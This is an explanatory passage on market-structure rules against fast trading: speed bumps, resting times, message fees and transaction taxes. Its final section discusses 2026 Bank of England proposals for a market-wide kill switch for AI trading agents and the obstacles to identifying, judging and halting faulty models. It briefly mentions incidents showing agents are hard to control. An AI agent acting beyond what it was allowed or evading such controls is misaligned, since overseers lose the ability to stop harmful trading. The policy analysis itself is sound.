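A delay that applies to everyone helps investors whose orders follow the market automatically. Many orders on IEX track the midpoint between the best bid and offer across all exchanges, and IEX updates their prices without the delay. When the market moves, IEX corrects these prices while a sniper's order to trade at the old price is still in the fibre. The delay does not help a market maker cancel an ordinary quote, because the cancellation also waits 350 microseconds.

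Other exchanges delay only orders that would trade immediately, which gives market makers time to update their quotes before those orders arrive. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015, and researchers disagree about its effect. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha did better while trading costs rose across the market. Anderson and colleagues, in a study for the Bank of Canada, found no evidence that market-wide costs had changed. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate in either study.

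The harm that Chen and colleagues report plausibly arises because a market maker with a head start can see a large order trading on other exchanges and cancel its quote on Alpha before the rest of that order arrives. Investors attracted by the quoted price then cannot trade at it. A one-sided delay can therefore reduce sniping but also make displayed liquidity less reliable.

### Resting times, order ratios and taxes

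A minimum resting time forbids traders from cancelling an order until it has been in the book for a set period. In 2012 the European Parliament proposed half a second, but the final MiFID II law left it out. The rule would stop traders from withdrawing quotes almost immediately, but it would also increase market makers' losses on stale quotes. In the sniping example, the market maker could no longer cancel, so its expected loss would rise from $33 to $40, and slower snipers would have time to join. The market maker would probably respond by quoting fewer shares at a wider spread. The Foresight study found little support for minimum resting times.

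An order-to-trade limit restricts how many messages a firm may send for each trade. MiFID II requires exchanges to calculate the ratio as

ratio = (number of orders / number of trades) − 1

and to repeat the calculation with volumes in place of numbers. A firm that sends 50,000 orders and makes 1,000 trades has a ratio of 49. In the MiFID II count, changes and cancellations add to the orders. Each exchange sets its own maximum, and some charge fees instead.

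| Where | What changed in 2012 | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Fee on orders above 100 per trade | Many fewer shares available at each price; spreads barely changed |
| Canada | Charge for every message | Messages and trades down 30%; spreads up 9% |
| Norway | Fee on orders above 70 per trade, ignoring orders that stayed at least a second | No clear loss of liquidity |

Friederich and Payne studied the Italian fee; Malinova, Park and Riordan studied the Canadian charge; and Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard studied the Norwegian fee. A market maker has to revise its quotes whenever prices move, so a charge on every message penalises the traders who supply bids. Norway's exemption meant that it charged mainly for orders that disappeared almost at once, which may explain its better result. The Italian result is worrying because the order book became thinner while the spread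 did not change, and the same pattern appeared shortly before the crashes of 2010 and 2014.

Transaction taxes discourage fast trading by making each trade more expensive. If a fast firm earns half a cent on a $50 share, its margin is 0.01%. A 0.2% tax would be 20 times that margin, so the firm would stop trading. Supporters expect such taxes to remove destabilising speculation and leave the market to long-term investors.

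France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of large French companies' shares in August 2012. Colliard and Hoffmann found that trading and liquidity fell, shares moved from short-term to long-term holders, and market quality did not improve. But the tax is a poor test of slowing HFT because it applied only to shares that buyers still held at the end of the day and exempted market makers. A separate French tax on rapidly cancelled orders covered only firms based in France, so it affected few traders. Taxes can also drive trading abroad. When Sweden doubled its tax in 1986, much of the trading in its most popular shares moved to London.

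### Fair trading and stable trading

Ending races would make trading cheaper and fairer, but a flash crash depends on whether anyone is willing to buy. The sterling crash of 2016 lasted 38 seconds. Auctions every tenth of a second would have divided that time into 380 auctions, and dealers could have withdrawn their bids before any of them. A batch auction sets its price from the orders it receives, so the price will be low if there are few bids.

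Speed bumps are even less relevant at their present length. IEX's delay protects investors from programs, but it is too short to give anyone time to think. A person's fastest reaction takes about 140 milliseconds, which is 400 times as long as the delay.

Slower trading could still make markets more stable. In the Bank of England staff model of sterling trading, crashes appeared when some traders became much faster than others. Auctions every 30 seconds would let slow investors respond at the same pace as programs, and might prevent that kind of crash. But they would delay prices far more than auctions every tenth of a second, and no market has tested them against a crash. Cheaper liquidity could also help indirectly, because market makers who lose less to snipers can afford to quote more shares, and a sale lowers the price less when the order book is thicker. But market makers could still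 cancel those extra bids in a crisis.

Several of these rules could make a crash worse. A message fee that thins the order book leaves fewer bids to absorb a large sale. A transaction tax discourages sellers, but also the arbitrage firms that bring buyers from one market to another. A minimum resting time gives traders a reason not to bid, and it keeps the bids they do make in place for only an extra half second, which is too short to stop the longer crashes. In the evaluations, none of these effects is large enough to show that the rule would cause a crash by itself.

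### A kill switch for AI models

The newest proposals would stop trading programs as a kill switch does, but across the whole market, as a circuit breaker does. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could restrict or halt trading everywhere if AI models malfunctioned and prices collapsed. Breeden presented this as something to investigate, along with whether AI agents' goals could include the public interest, and doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

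The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. In the July edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank asked whether regulators have the information, warning signs and powers to contain the combined behaviour of many models. To study this, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios.

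In September, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A switch that turns off an AI model everywhere would differ from one that stops only its trades. In November, the committee pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them (Bank of England, 2026, *Financial Stability Report*). Business Quarter reports that the committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

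Members of an expert group that advises the Bank of England and the FCA had already discussed the difficulties in February. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their views, which are not official policy. They considered whether agents might decide too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, and some asked whether a kill switch might also block payments that the financial system needs. Others asked whether AI raised any problem that ordinary algorithms did not. One answer was that AI models can respond differently to the same input and that many firms may use them at once.

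A selective switch would first have to identify the orders. EU and British rules already require firms to record which algorithm decided on a trade and which one executed it. But the code they record identifies the firm's own algorithm, not the language model behind it, so two firms that use the same faulty model would have unrelated codes. A small investor's agent may be even harder to recognise, because its orders can look like the investor's own. For consumer agents, Business Quarter says that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A trading switch would need the same facts, plus the model's name and version, before the order arrived.

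Someone would then have to decide that the model was faulty, but hundreds of agents selling after a false report look the same as hundreds selling after a true one. The model's supplier might know that a recent update had gone wrong, but members of the expert group noted that suppliers can change their models at short notice and that customers have little insight into the changes. They also warned that failures can coincide even when the underlying models differ. A switch aimed at one model would then miss the rest.

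Stopping every AI order could also remove more buyers than sellers. In this invented example, AI programs account for 3,000 of the shares for sale and 6,000 of the bids.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for immediate sale | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Shares that buyers have bid for | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Shares without a buyer | 0 | 1,000 |

The market could absorb all the sales until the authorities intervened. A switch that blocked only new orders for immediate sale would avoid this, but it would also trap investors with good reasons to sell and prevent some programs from hedging.

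Regulators' limited authority is another obstacle. The Bank of England cannot stop trading in New York, and agents that lost access to one country's market might sell in another. An automatic switch would act quickly but produce false alarms, while one that needed several regulators' agreement would probably come too late. Either would attract hackers, since anyone who gained control of it could stop a large part of the market.

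An ordinary circuit breaker avoids most of these problems because it stops everybody, so nobody has to work out who is at fault. A selective switch is worth the trouble only if it lets the rest of the market keep trading. Limits inside each broker could do part of the same job more simply. In the experiment with simulated AI agents, an automatic ten-minute freeze on their orders greatly reduced the fall after bad news, without anyone judging whether the model was faulty. Any such system would still need a plan for switching the agents back on, because if they all returned at once and were still using the same old report, they might all try to sell again.
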